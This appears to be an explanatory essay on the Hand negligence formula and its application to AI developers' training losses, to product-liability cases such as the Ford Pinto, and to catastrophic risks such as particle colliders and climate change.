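A developer chooses how much weight the loss function gives to harm, whereas a court values the harm independently. Suppose the chatbot's developer gives harm a weight of 4, but the harm to other people justifies a weight of 9. Training stops at a caution of 0.8, which is optimal by the developer's measure. A court using the higher weight would find that a little more caution reduces weighted harm at a rate of 3.6 and usefulness at a rate of only 1.6. Reaching the training optimum is therefore evidence of reasonable care only if the weights are right.

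Developers often choose a loss function partly for convenience. A count of mistakes is a poor training target because it jumps in whole numbers and has no useful slope. *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning* explains that developers use a smooth substitute instead, and that experiments usually guide which one they choose.

Finally, a finding of negligence is pass or fail. If due care for the chatbot is a caution level of 0.9, a developer at 0.89 may have to pay for a patient's whole injury, while one at 0.9 pays nothing, and more caution would not help it in court. In training, moving from 0.89 to 0.9 changes the loss only slightly.

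*Reasonable AI* (Diamantis, 2025) proposes a test that would bring the law closer to an average: an AI system would be negligent if it causes injuries more often than the combined rate for all the people and AI systems doing the same thing. Suppose human drivers cause one injury per million miles and drive 900 million miles a year, while a self-driving system causes 0.5 per million and drives another 100 million. The combined rate is 0.95, so the system passes. Now suppose that years later people drive only 100 million miles a year, the old system drives 450 million, and a newer system that causes 0.3 injuries per million also drives 450 million. The combined rate is now 0.46, so the old system fails even though it is no more dangerous than before. Diamantis regards this tightening of the standard as an advantage.

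Under the proposal, courts don't have to look for a particular missing precaution inside a neural network. But it leaves out B, so a system could fail even if nobody could have made it safer at a reasonable cost, or pass despite lacking a cheap safeguard if its overall record was good. And if a court counts only how often injuries happen, it treats a broken wrist the same as a death.

### The developer's decision and the model's

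The bank's software applies a Hand-like test to every payment, but no court would ask whether the software had been negligent. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) explains that an AI system is property under current law, and nobody can sue it. Negligence concerns the people who build, release and use the system. According to an article in Lawfare, an online publication on law and security, courts can hear claims against developers without new legislation.

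The test can give different results for the model and the developer. Suppose the software lets through 1,000 payments, each with a 0.1% chance of fraud. Each decision is correct, because the expected loss is $1 and a call costs $2. But if the frauds are independent, the chance of at least one is about 63%. *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (2021) warns that automation can turn tiny chances into large ones in this way. It adds that the acceptable probability of a bad outcome depends on its severity, so a programmer has to rank outcomes by severity.

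Phoning all 1,000 customers would cost $2,000 to prevent an expected loss of $1,000, so it still isn't worthwhile. But suppose the developer could have removed the risk from all these payments with a single $600 software repair. Leaving out the repair fails the Hand test, even though every decision the software made passes it. For the developer, P and L cover everything the system will do after its release, and B can include precautions the model can't take, such as more testing or a later launch.

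An accident in October 2023, described by Mukherjee and Chang, shows the difference. A driverless car run by Cruise dragged a pedestrian trapped underneath it after a collision. The car's sensors had detected the pedestrian, but its software misclassified the collision and pulled the car over, which is a sensible default after most collisions. A negligence court would ask whether Cruise should have added a check for someone under the car, and what that check would have cost.

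### What legal writers propose

*An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation* (Hurwitz and Lu, 2026) describes tort law as the area of law most likely to govern harms from AI. Writers disagree about how useful the Hand formula is for assessing these harms. Atkinson and Morrison say that AI's harms are "still best understood" under it, but they then restate it backwards, making the developer liable when the expected harm is *less* than the burden. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* mentions the formula as a definition of negligence that some scholars use and others dispute.

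Atkinson and Morrison worry mainly about B, the burden of precautions. A general-purpose model can do so many things that nobody knows which precautions are reasonable. Courts often look to an industry's customs, but AI companies treat their methods as trade secrets, so outsiders can't tell what a company means when it says it "cleans" its data. Atkinson and Morrison ask whether strict liability would suit such systems better, but they don't take a side.

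Htin argues in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* that the formula's burden (B) is undefined, its probability largely unforeseeable and its loss unbounded. In Htin's example, a hospital uses AI to find tumors from patterns in scans that no human can see. A doctor cannot check the result, so B is effectively infinite and there is no negligence under the formula. That conclusion holds only for the doctor's check. The hospital could still have tested the tool on old scans with known diagnoses, and a court could ask what that would have cost.

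Htin also points out that people watching a usually reliable system tend to trust it too much and stop paying attention. In the formula's terms, a human reviewer may lower p much less than one would expect from the reviewer's salary.

To make the formula workable, Htin would define B as the cost of complying with a recognized safety standard, such as the risk management framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Compliance would count as evidence of reasonable care. Developers would know in advance what to do, but someone would still have to decide whether the standard is strict enough. Hand warned in his opinion about the tugs without radios that a whole industry can lag behind.

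To estimate P, Htin proposes that companies report serious failures and near misses to a central database, so that a failure nobody could have foreseen one year becomes a known risk the next. Insurers would help, because they collect accident data and charge for risk. Htin suggests that a company will adopt a safety measure if it costs less than the premium, though more exactly it must cost less than the resulting reduction in the premium.

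Fathom, a US policy group, is concerned that judges and juries who aren't experts set the standard of care only after someone has been harmed, when the technology may have changed too much for the verdict to guide anyone. Negligence claims are still going ahead. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother alleges that her son's dependence on a chatbot led to his suicide. The court let her negligence claim proceed on the allegation that the developers knew of the risks when they released the product.

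Mukherjee and Chang make the most direct link between the formula and the internals of an AI system, proposing that the system's own risk assessments could serve as evidence of P and L. Many commercial systems record warnings or confidence scores when an output may break a safety rule, and a plaintiff could demand those records. B would be the cost of a stronger safeguard, such as a better filter or human approval for certain actions. Mukherjee and Chang compare the records to a manufacturer's internal safety studies, which courts accept as evidence of what the company knew. They also argue that a developer who ignores such warnings is in a worse position than the tug owners in *The T.J. Hooper*, who had no working radio to warn them.

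A system's own outputs seem to be strong evidence that its developer had notice of a danger, but they are a weaker source of numbers for the Hand formula. A score of 0.9 for "violent content" is not a 90% chance that someone will get hurt, and even an actual probability estimate would need calibrating before anyone multiplied it by a loss. The score also doesn't put a value on the injury. If the system's loss function contains a weight for harm, that weight is the developer's own valuation, which the court has to check. A warning that the system first produced after its release can't show what the developer knew beforehand, though it can bear on the decision to keep the system running.

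Mukherjee and Chang go further and suggest that developers should answer for risks described in their training data, though they accept that courts have yet to work out the limits. Those limits would need to be tight, because training data drawn from much of the internet describes nearly every known hazard, and almost anything would otherwise count as foreseeable.

Using the records as evidence could also encourage developers to keep fewer. A court could respond as Hand did to the missing radios, by treating the lack of a cheap and useful warning system as a failure to take care.

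## Do courts and juries decide negligence by adding up costs and losses?

Legal scholars have argued for half a century about whether courts use the Hand formula to decide negligence, and whether they should. The proposals for applying the formula to AI assume that courts do use it. Juries usually decide whether a defendant was careless, and they rarely hear of the formula. Wright (2003), in *Hand, Posner, and the Myth of the "Hand Formula"*, reports that standard jury instructions leave it out, with one very limited exception.

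### How often judges use the formula

Wright, a law professor in Chicago, counted how often courts cited *Carroll Towing* between 1947 and July 2002. His figures add up to 150 citations, or fewer than three a year. The US Supreme Court cited the case once, in passing. State courts cited it 49 times, and the courts of 27 states never did. Federal appeals courts cited it 57 times, but 25 of those came from the Seventh Circuit in Chicago, all after Posner became a judge there. Almost all of the 25 were by Posner or Frank Easterbrook, a former University of Chicago colleague who shares his economic approach.

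Hand didn't rely on the formula much either. By Wright's count, he mentioned it in eleven opinions between 1938 and 1949 and never used it to decide whether someone had been negligent. In the last of these, *Moisan v. Loftus*, a passenger was injured when a truck skidded on ice. Hand wrote that the cost of care is the only factor that can ever be given a number, and often not even that. He called attempts to calculate the factors "illusory" and said they were useful at most for showing which factor matters in a given case.

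Posner and Landes accept that few decisions use the algebra, but they claim that Hand made explicit "what had long been the implicit meaning of negligence". A citation count can't refute that claim, because a judge can weigh costs against risks without mentioning Hand. So Wright also reviewed the decisions that Posner discusses. He concludes that none of them supports the economic reading, and that Posner's summaries misstate or omit facts and reasoning that don't fit it. He adds that neither Posner nor Easterbrook has managed to use the formula to resolve the negligence issue in any case, even though both wanted to.

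That last point seems the most damaging, since these two judges had every reason to make the formula work. The claim about implicit use is harder to test, because when an opinion gives no figures for B, P or L, a reader can usually think of some that produce the court's result.

Wright also thinks the formula gives wrong answers. The law doesn't require a bystander to take a significant risk to rescue a stranger, even if the stranger would gain more than the bystander stands to lose. If the bystander tries and gets hurt, courts don't call the attempt careless unless it was foolhardy. Adding up expected gains and losses would often give the opposite answer in both situations. Wright thinks it matters who puts whom at risk and for whose benefit, which a sum of gains and losses doesn't include.

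Stephen Gilles, another legal scholar, has defended the formula without accepting Posner's version. *The Disaggregated Hand Formula* quotes him as writing in 2001 that courts in a majority of states recognize Hand's balancing approach as authoritative. But Gilles found it nearly impossible to reconcile Hand's position with Posner's economic reading. Wright notes that Gilles found a "disproportionate-cost" test in English cases, under which a defendant may leave out a precaution only if it costs far more than it saves. Under that test, the barge owner could do without night attendants, who cost $7,500 and save $1,000. But he would probably have to hire a daytime attendant who cost $7,000 and saved $6,000, which the Hand formula doesn't require.

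Gilles and Wright can both be right about the courts, because a judge may recite a test and then decide the case on other grounds.

### Ordinary care and justified care

Benjamin Zipursky, a law professor, would remove the formula from negligence law. In *Reasonableness In and Out of Negligence Law* (2015), he treats negligence as a failure to take the ordinary care that people owe one another. On this view, a juror deciding whether a driver was careless thinks about how a reasonable person drives, rather than calculating whether the benefit of another second of attention would have outweighed the burden.

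Keating (2015), in *Must the Hand Formula Not Be Named?*, agrees with most of this but defends the formula. He says it suits businesses that impose the same risk repeatedly and have time to plan. It is less useful for one-off mistakes, such as that of Menlove, an English farmer who stacked his hay dangerously in the 1830s. Everyone could see that Menlove should have stacked it differently, and the court had to decide only whether his poor judgment excused him. But when a towing company decides whether to equip its tugs with radios, the right precaution is unclear, and it is natural to ask how likely a wreck is, how bad it would be and how much a radio costs.

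Keating's main argument concerns custom. In 1890 a Pennsylvania court held that "the unbending test" of negligence was the ordinary usage of the business, so a company was not liable if it did what its competitors did. Hand rejected that idea in *The T.J. Hooper*, and his later formula gave courts a way to judge whether a custom was good enough. In 1996 New Jersey's highest court found that most American blood banks had been negligent in the early 1980s because they did not screen blood adequately for HIV, though all of them would have passed a test of customary care.

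Zipursky could answer that an ordinarily careful blood bank would have screened, whatever other blood banks did. But a jury would still need some way to tell what an ordinarily careful blood bank would do, and the obvious way is to compare the danger of infected blood with the cost of screening it.

Keating and Zipursky both reject the economic reading, which treats the people who create a risk and the people who bear it as a single owner. Keating blames Posner, not Hand, for this reading. In *Conway v. O'Brien*, Hand wrote that deciding what care is due always involves a "choice between incommensurables", things with no common scale. Keating's example is a toy figure with a spinning blade. Someone has to decide whether one child's fun with a more realistic toy is worth another child's injury, and no market price settles that question. He argues that negligence law gives bodily safety special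 weight, as do the federal rules that require every feasible precaution against some grave risks.

If Keating is right, the formula lists what a court should consider but not how much of one factor makes up for another. It would then match expected-loss training less closely, because a loss function has to fix those trade-offs in advance.

### Comparing people one pair at a time

Emad Atiq, a professor of law and philosophy at Cornell, keeps the arithmetic but changes what goes into it. In *The Disaggregated Hand Formula*, published in the *California Law Review* in 2026, he considers precautions that affect many people. The usual approach adds up everyone's burdens and everyone's expected losses and finds negligence when

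$$\sum_i B_i < \sum_i P_i L_i.$$

Here B_i is the burden of the precaution on person i, and P_iL_i is that person's expected loss without it. Atiq objects that, in a sum, tiny savings for many people can outweigh a very heavy loss to one person. He gives two examples.

In "Lone Resident", a company could spend $1,001 to remove a 10% risk of $10,000 in property damage to a town's only affected resident. 100 shareholders would split the cost equally. In "Sharp Envelopes", Kima sells envelopes to 1,000,001 people, each of whom has a 1% chance of a paper cut that costs $1 in bandages and ointment. A safer design would cost her $10,000, which she couldn't recover by raising her prices.

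| | Lone Resident | Sharp Envelopes |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost of the precaution | $1,001 | $10,000 |
| Total expected loss without it | $1,000 | $10,000.01 |
| Result from comparing totals | Not negligent | Negligent |
| Heaviest burden on one person | $10.01 | $10,000 |
| Heaviest expected loss to one person | $1,000 | $0.01 |
| Result from comparing individuals | Negligent | Not negligent |

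Atiq's method starts with the person who would bear the heaviest burden and the person who faces the heaviest expected loss. It also needs a tolerance, E, which is the largest difference between two people's stakes that still counts as a tie. The method then goes as follows:

1. If the expected loss exceeds the burden by more than E, the defendant should have taken the precaution.
2. If the burden exceeds the expected loss by more than E, the defendant may leave it out.
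3. If the difference is no more than E, set those two people aside and compare the next-heaviest burden with the next-heaviest expected loss.
4. If one side runs out of people, the other side wins, provided that its next person has more than E at stake.
5. If every comparison is a tie, compare the totals in the usual way.

Suppose the tolerance, E, is $500. The resident has $989.99 more at stake than any shareholder, so the company is negligent. Kima has almost $10,000 more at stake than any buyer, so she isn't negligent. But Atiq's example of a tolerance is $10,000, which would make both cases ties. The totals would then decide them, and both results would be reversed. In a footnote, he suggests using a ratio instead of a difference, which seems to work better for small sums. The resident's stake is about 100 times a shareholder's, and Kima's is a million times a buyer's.

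Atiq bases his moral argument on impartiality, the idea that people should not treat others' interests as less important than their own. The ordinary Hand formula already meets this requirement when there is one injurer and one victim. For larger groups, he uses the philosopher John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", in which people choose a rule before knowing who they will be. Atiq argues that a shareholder who might turn out to be the resident would vote to pay the $10.01.

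That isn't quite right if the shareholder cares only about averages. With an equal chance of being any of the 101 people, he would expect to lose $9.91 if the company takes the precaution and $9.90 if it doesn't, so he would vote against it. He would vote for it only if he dislikes the risk of a large loss or prefers a more equal outcome. Atiq assumes for simplicity that people don't mind risk, so his argument has to depend on equality. He makes that argument separately, noting that each shareholder is $10 worse off with the precaution, while the resident is $1,000 worse off on average without it.

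Jotwell's *Does the Hand Formula Express Efficiency or Justice or Both*, a largely favorable review, points out that a rule based on the worst-affected person can be very demanding. If a few passengers had a rare genetic disorder that made sudden braking fatal, carmakers might have to redesign every car for them. The reviewer also worries about complex products. A five-cent safety feature adds little to the cost of a lighter, but hundreds of small safety features could make a car too expensive for poorer buyers.

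In a reply published with the review, Atiq accepts much of this. He suggests increasing E when helping one person would heavily burden everyone else, but not so much that the individual comparison stops mattering. For complex products, he would perhaps hold companies responsible only for the most glaring and feasible design changes. These limits are sensible, but they make the result depend on the value a court chooses for E, which the method doesn't determine.

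### The Pinto, hot coffee and lighters

Atiq thinks his version explains three well-known cases better than a comparison of totals does.

| Case | Total cost of the precaution | Total expected loss | Burden on each person | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ford Pinto | $137 million | $49.5 million | Up to $11 a car | Jury verdict against Ford |
| McDonald's coffee | No figure | No figure | Cooler coffee | Jury verdict against McDonald's |
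| Scripto lighters | $50 million | $205–270 million | 1 to 5 cents a lighter | Claim allowed to proceed, then settled |

The Pinto was a small car that Ford began designing in 1968 on a rushed schedule. In May 1972 one stalled on a California freeway, another car hit it from behind, and it caught fire. The driver, Lilly Gray, died, and her 13-year-old passenger, Richard Grimshaw, was severely burned. The jury awarded Grimshaw about $2.5 million in compensation and $125 million in punitive damages to punish Ford. The trial judge reduced the punitive award to $3.5 million.

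The famous figures come from a memo in which Ford argued against a proposed federal safety rule. Ford estimated that the rule would prevent 180 deaths, at $200,000 each, and 180 serious burn injuries, at $67,000 each. The deaths and injuries come to about $48 million, and 2,100 burned-out vehicles make up the rest of the $49.5 million. The $137 million is $11 each for 11 million cars and 1.5 million light trucks, roughly a year's sales for the whole industry.

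The law professor Gary Schwartz pointed out in *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991) that the memo wasn't a calculation about the Pinto. According to the legal blog Overlawyered's summary of his findings, the memo dealt with American cars in general and with rollovers, whereas the Pinto's notorious weakness was in rear-end collisions. The $200,000 was the regulator's figure for the value of a life, not Ford's estimate of what it would have to pay a victim's family in court. The memo dates from 1973, the year after the accident, so it can't be the reason Ford built the car as it did.

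The appeal court's opinion has better numbers for a Hand calculation. According to Tamura (1981), in *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co*, Ford's crash tests showed that the fuel tank could rupture at 21 miles an hour, and senior managers knew this. A shield between the tank and the bolts that could puncture it would have cost $2.35 a car. A stronger rear structure, a smooth axle, a better bumper and more crush space would have cost $15.30 altogether. With those changes, the tank would have survived a hit at 34 to 38 miles an hour from a car the size of the one that hit Gray's. Tamura was summarizing the evidence in the light most favorable to the plaintiffs, as appeal courts do after a verdict. Even so, the evidence suggests that Ford might have failed an ordinary Hand test for the Pinto itself.

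The verdict is also limited evidence about negligence. The jury considered Grimshaw's claim under both negligence and strict liability, but the Gray family's claim under strict liability alone. It could award punitive damages only if it found malice.

Atiq uses the memo's figures, which give an average loss from deaths and burns of about $4.40 a car, less than $11. He argues that a fair comparison should use the customer with the most to lose, and a 13-year-old has more years ahead of him than the average victim. Valuing a life at $1 million instead of $200,000 raises the expected loss to about $17.50, more than $11.

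However, the result of that calculation depends entirely on the higher value of life. If every death counted as $1 million, the total loss would be about $192 million, and the ordinary formula would require the $11 fix too. Atiq would presumably reply that the higher value applies only to some victims, and that people who drive a lot face more than the average risk. That may well be true, but he doesn't estimate the risk for anyone in particular.

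The coffee case offers even less to calculate with. McDonald's served its coffee at 180°F, and a 79-year-old customer, Stella Liebeck, spilled some in her lap and needed skin grafts. Coffee twenty degrees cooler would have taken five to seven seconds longer to burn her that badly. The company had received 700 burn complaints in ten years. It replied that its typical drive-through customer had a long way to go and wanted the coffee to stay hot. The jury awarded $2.7 million in punitive damages, and the judge later cut the total award to $640,000.

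One juror said afterwards that "there was a person behind every number", which Atiq takes as a sign that the jurors were comparing individuals. But the burden of a lukewarm coffee at the end of a long drive should be compared with the *risk* of third-degree burns, not with the burns themselves, which are certainly worse. That risk can't be calculated from 700 complaints without the number of cups sold. Atiq says only that his reading is plausible.

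In *Calles v. Scripto-Tokai*, a mother argued that the manufacturer should have childproofed a utility lighter. Here too, the precaution would have cost less than the damage it prevented, $50 million compared with at least $205 million. The Illinois Supreme Court agreed that a jury could find negligence, but the parties settled, so no jury had to decide.

Atiq adds that childproofing would have cost each buyer at most five cents, while the average expected loss per person was $60. He gets the $60 by spreading $300 million of losses over five million people. But if the $50 million is the total extra cost of all the lighters, it covers at least a billion of them, and the expected loss per lighter is no more than 27 cents. That is still more than the precaution costs, but only because total losses already exceeded total costs, and dividing both totals by the same number doesn't disaggregate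 them. Atiq's method depends on how much greater the danger is in a home with a three-year-old than in one with no children.

*Calles* therefore isn't evidence for either version of the formula over the other, because both give the same answer. The Pinto and coffee verdicts fit Atiq's version, but they also fit other explanations.

His method may be more useful for showing which facts a court should look for. Parents are suing the makers of the infant formulas Similac and Enfamil over illness and deaths among babies. Defenders of the companies say the lawsuits could reduce the supply of formula for premature babies. If a safer formula cost so much that poor families couldn't feed their babies, the heaviest burden on any one person would be a baby's malnutrition. But some plaintiffs say they paid up to twice the price of generic brands. If those generics are at least as safe, parents who couldn't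 afford the improved formula could buy a generic, and the heaviest burden would be only a higher price.

### Juries and companies that do the calculation

Another explanation for the Pinto verdict is that jurors dislike seeing a company weigh lives against money at all. Viscusi (2000), in *Corporate Risk Analysis*, tested this on almost 500 people eligible for jury service. Each person considered a car accident in which the manufacturer had left out a safety improvement. The scenarios differed in whether the company had first compared the improvement's cost with its benefits, and in how much it had valued a life.

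Participants awarded punitive damages more often when the company had done a sound analysis showing that the improvement wasn't worth its cost. If jurors applied the Hand formula, that analysis should have helped the company. Putting a higher value on life made the punishment heavier.

Viscusi sees the same pattern in real trials. In 1999 a Los Angeles jury ordered General Motors to pay $4.8 billion in punitive damages after people were burned in a Chevrolet Malibu, partly because the company had analyzed fire risks alongside the cost of design changes. Another jury awarded $250 million against Chrysler after a six-year-old, Sergio Jimenez, was thrown from a minivan when its rear door opened in a crash. A new latch would have cost $100,000 for tooling and 50 cents a vehicle.

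Viscusi suspects that jurors in such cases compare the 50 cents with the dead child and forget the probability. If a life is worth $5 million, and tooling costs are ignored, a 50-cent part is worth fitting only if it saves at least one life per ten million vehicles. A juror who ignored the probability would find against the company in almost every fatal case, since hardly any precaution costs more than the value of a life. Atiq's test, by contrast, multiplies the harm by its probability before comparing it with anyone's burden.

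The participants in the experiment gave individual answers to a hypothetical case, whereas real jurors sit through a trial and argue with each other. ExxonMobil partly sponsored the research that Viscusi and several colleagues later collected in a book on punitive damages. The results also don't show what the participants objected to. They may have disliked putting a price on life, or they may have thought it worse to leave a danger in place after studying it. Testing Atiq's explanation would require keeping total costs and risks the same while varying how evenly they fell on different people.

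If Viscusi's result holds for real juries, a company has a reason not to study its own risks, or at least not to record the study. A developer that trains a model with an explicit weight on harm has created such a record. Its lawyers might prefer a loss function with no explicit term for injury, even though omitting the term would not make the model safer.

### Averages over people

For a fixed group of people, the average loss is the total divided by the size of the group, so ranking precautions by either one gives the same order. Like the total, a model's average loss over its users therefore doesn't show how unevenly the losses are spread, which is one reason some researchers train models to reduce the loss of the worst-off group instead.

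Averaging gains and losses across people is easiest to defend when everyone both creates and bears the risk, as drivers more or less do. A driver who saves time under a lenient rule also faces other drivers who follow it, and over the years the gains and losses may roughly balance for each person. The resident in Atiq's example, however, gets nothing from the shareholders' savings. If the resident objects to bearing the risk for them, pointing out that the group as a whole comes out a dollar ahead doesn't answer the objection.

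A more equal result can cost more in total. Atiq illustrates this with New Zealand, where a public fund compensates accident victims whether or not anyone was careless. He simplifies the scheme to two people who share each loss equally through their taxes. In the timber yard example, the lowest total cost was $300 a month, of which the owner paid $100 for clearing sawdust and the neighbor bore $200 in expected fire damage. If they split the damage equally, the owner would spend only about $41 on clearing. The total would rise to $324, but the owner would bear $183 of it and the neighbor $141. (With millions of taxpayers the owner's share of the damage would be close to zero, and so would his reason to clear anything. Atiq thinks the scheme suits driving better, because careless drivers also endanger themselves.)

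The extra $24 is wasted if we judge by the average. Someone who cares about the neighbor may still think it worth paying, and better estimates of P or L won't settle that disagreement. The example of the passengers with the rare disorder shows that judging only by the worst-off person isn't satisfactory either. A standard based on an average therefore needs a separate limit on how much risk any one person may bear for other people's benefit. Courts or legislators would have to choose and defend that limit, because neither the Hand formula nor a training loss provides one.

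## What happens to the formula when the possible loss has no limit?

The barge and the timber yard could each do only limited damage. In 2008, plaintiffs asked a federal court in Hawaii to stop the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), which smashes particles together in a 27-kilometer ring under the French-Swiss border. Critics feared that a collision might create a microscopic black hole that would grow until it consumed the Earth. The court dismissed the case for lack of jurisdiction, so it never considered whether the danger was real. In *The Black Hole Case*, Johnson (2009) worked out what a judge would have faced if the case had gone ahead.

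He tries the Hand formula, among other tools. The precaution is to leave the collider switched off, so B is the value of the lost research. P is the chance that the collider destroys the Earth, and L is the loss if it does. If no amount of money could make up for losing the Earth and everyone on it, L is infinite.

Two physicists, Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano, had studied the danger and concluded that there was "no risk of any significance whatsoever". Johnson points out that this could fairly be read as a probability of zero or of one in a trillion. If the probability is zero, the expected loss is zero and the collider can run. (Zero times infinity is undefined in ordinary arithmetic, but a disaster that cannot happen adds nothing to an average.) If it is one in a trillion, the expected loss is infinite and no discovery could justify switching the machine on.

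An infinite L also makes it impossible to rank precautions. Suppose a $1 million inspection would cut the chance of disaster from two in a trillion to one in a trillion. The expected loss is infinite with or without the inspection, so the formula can't show any benefit from it. Leaving the collider off might also carry a tiny risk of extinction. The physicist Stephen Hawking called the LHC vital to humanity's long-term survival. If there is any chance that he was right, both choices have an infinite expected loss and the formula can't rank them.

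### A price for everyone on Earth

Posner, who had made the economic reading of the formula famous, used a finite loss instead. His book *Catastrophe* (2004) considers an earlier machine, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider at Brookhaven. The fear was of "strangelets", hypothetical clumps of matter that might convert any ordinary matter they touched. *The Big One*, Parson's (2007) review of the book, describes the worst case as a chain reaction that would reduce the Earth to a very dense ball about 100 meters across.

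Johnson set out Posner's calculation, then repeated it with slightly different numbers. The totals cover ten years of operation and are discounted to present value.

| | Posner | Johnson |
|---|---|---|
| Research benefits per year | $250 million | $350 million |
| Total benefits | $2.1 billion | $3.0 billion |
| Cost of building and running the collider | $1.7 billion | $1.7 billion |
| Value of one life | $50,000 | $35,000 |
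| Loss if the Earth is destroyed | $500 trillion | $180 trillion |
| Probability over ten years | 1 in a million | 1 in a million |
| Expected loss | $500 million | $180 million |
| Net benefit | −$100 million | +$1.1 billion |

In Hand's terms, Posner's B is the benefit of the research minus its cost, or $400 million. His PL is $500 million, so the collider should stay off. With Johnson's numbers, B is $1.3 billion and PL is $180 million, so it should run.

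Posner admitted that he had "plucked" his $250 million a year "out of the air", and Johnson says the same of his $350 million. Johnson's $180 trillion seems to leave out an adjustment for future generations that Posner had made. With that adjustment, the loss is about $350 trillion and the net benefit is still positive, at about $950 million. Either of Johnson's changes alone would have reversed Posner's result.

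Posner got the $50,000 by adjusting economists' usual estimate of the value of a life, which is based on the extra pay people demand for dangerous jobs. If workers want $500 more a year to accept an extra 1-in-10,000 chance of death, they value a life at $5 million, which is roughly what such studies find. Posner noticed that this relationship doesn't hold for large risks, since few people would accept an even chance of death at any price. He guessed that it also doesn't hold for tiny risks, for which people might want no compensation at all, so he cut the value of a life about a hundredfold for probabilities below one in a million. Six billion people at $50,000 each come to $300 trillion. He doubled that to $600 trillion to allow for future lives, then discounted it to $500 trillion.

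Johnson objects that "Dead is dead". A peach either carries a lethal germ or it doesn't, and someone who dies from eating it is no less dead because the odds were a billion to one. The Hand formula already multiplies the loss, L, by its probability, P, so reducing L because P is small mistakenly counts the low probability twice.

Parson rejects all three of Posner's reasons for cutting the value of life when the risk is tiny. Posner says that studies of dangerous jobs don't cover such small risks. But at $5 million a life, a one-in-a-million risk is worth only $5, so such studies would be very hard to do, and their absence isn't evidence for a lower value. Posner also says that people ignore tiny risks, but they tend to overestimate the ones that are unfamiliar, uncontrollable or dreaded. Finally, Posner argues by analogy with large risks, but the standard models of why people refuse large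 risks give a constant value of life once the risk is below about one in a thousand.

Strangely, the cut also makes an asteroid that kills a quarter of humanity count as five times worse than one that kills everyone. Posner counts a ten-kilometer asteroid that kills everyone as a $600 trillion loss. A two-kilometer asteroid that kills 1.5 billion people is more likely, so he values those lives at $2 million each, for a total of $3 quadrillion.

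Restoring the usual $5 million per life makes the loss from extinction $30 quadrillion and the case against the collider much stronger. Johnson doesn't think this settles the matter, because L could be almost any number. He takes a published value of $129,000 for one year of life and multiplies it by six billion people and by the five billion years before the Sun destroys the Earth, which gives $3.87 septillion, or nearly four trillion trillion dollars. But American common law gives no damages for death itself, and later statutes compensate only for losses such as those of surviving relatives. If everyone died instantly, there would be no survivors to compensate, and L might be zero.

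### The probability is no firmer

Brookhaven and CERN, the European laboratory that built the LHC, both had physicists estimate upper bounds on the chance of a strangelet disaster. Parson redid Posner's calculation with some of these bounds, and the rest of the table uses the same arithmetic. All the inputs except the probability are Posner's.

| Upper bound on the chance per year | Expected loss over ten years | Net benefit |
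|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50,000 (Brookhaven, most cautious case) | $100 billion | −$99.6 billion |
| 1 in 500,000 (Brookhaven, main case) | $10 billion | −$9.6 billion |
| 1 in 10 million (Posner's own figure) | $500 million | −$100 million |
| 1 in 500 million (CERN) | $10 million | +$390 million |
| 1 in 500 billion (Brookhaven, least cautious case) | $10,000 | +$400 million |

Posner chose a figure between the two teams' estimates, but he was using an early Brookhaven draft with a main bound of 1 in 5 million, which the team later raised to 1 in 500,000. All of these bounds are upper limits rather than best guesses, so a physicist who says that the chance is below 1 in 500,000 may believe that it is zero.

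The same method works much better for asteroids. Astronomers can track objects that come near the Earth, and craters here and on the Moon show how often large ones hit. Posner divides annual spending on the threat, about $4 million, by the $3 quadrillion loss from a two-kilometer strike. The result, roughly 1 in 800 million, is the annual probability at which the spending would equal the expected loss. Scientists put the real probability at about 1 in 250,000, so he concludes that society should spend more. Parson finds this persuasive, and the conclusion would hold even if either number were off by a factor of 100.

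It still doesn't show *how much* more. Posner compares total spending with total expected loss, whereas the cheapest level of care depends on what the next dollar prevents. Suppose spending E reduces the probability to P = kE⁻ᵃ, where k is a constant and a measures how well spending works. The total cost, E + PL, is lowest when

$$E = aPL.$$

The budget should equal the expected loss only if a is 1. If a is 0.1, doubling the budget cuts the risk by only about 7%, and the right budget is a tenth of the expected loss. If nothing could deflect an asteroid, both a and the right budget would be zero.

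### Losses that have no average

So far L has been a single number, but most hazards can cause losses ranging from slight to enormous. The expected loss can then be infinite even though every possible loss is finite.

Suppose that when a certain chemical plant has an accident, the chance that the damage exceeds x million dollars is 1/√(1 + x). The chance of more than $99 million is 10%. For more than about $10 billion it is 1%, and for more than about $1 trillion it is 0.1%. Each time the damage grows a hundredfold, the probability falls only tenfold, so the larger accidents add more to the average than the smaller ones do. If the plant's liability stops at M million dollars, its average payment per accident, in millions, is

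$$\int_0^M \frac{dx}{\sqrt{1+x}} = 2\left(\sqrt{1+M} - 1\right).$$

With a cap of $99 million, the average loss is $18 million. The average rises to $198 million with a cap of about $10 billion, and to roughly $2 billion with a cap of about $1 trillion. Without a cap, there is no finite average. Averaging the losses from past accidents wouldn't help, because the result would keep jumping whenever a new largest loss occurred.

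This is a Pareto distribution, the usual example of a fat tail, in which the probability of extreme outcomes falls slowly as their size grows. Most fat tails are less extreme than the chemical plant's and have a finite average, but they still greatly affect the probability of rare outcomes. *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* (Pindyck, 2010) compares two distributions for global warming by the end of the century, both of which give about a 10% chance of more than 4.5°C.

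| Warming of at least | Thin tail (exponential) | Fat tail (Pareto) |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5°C | 10.5% | 10.3% |
| 10°C | 0.67% | 4.1% |
| 20°C | 0.0045% | 1.7% |

At 20°C the fat tail gives a probability nearly 400 times higher. Pindyck knew of no data that could show which distribution was right.

### The dismal theorem

The economist Martin Weitzman argued that people should expect fat tails whenever they have to learn about a danger from limited experience. Suppose a forecaster thinks that some error follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The chance of an error above 6 is then about one in a billion. But if there is a 1% chance that the standard deviation is really 3, in which case an error above 6 has a probability of about 2.3%, the overall chance rises to about 1 in 4,400. Nearly all of that chance comes from the possibility that the forecaster has the wrong curve.

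Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, considers a forecaster who uses a bell curve but can't rule out any value for its spread, however large. Averaging over all the possible spreads produces a fat-tailed curve. The tail gets thinner with more data but remains fat after any finite amount.

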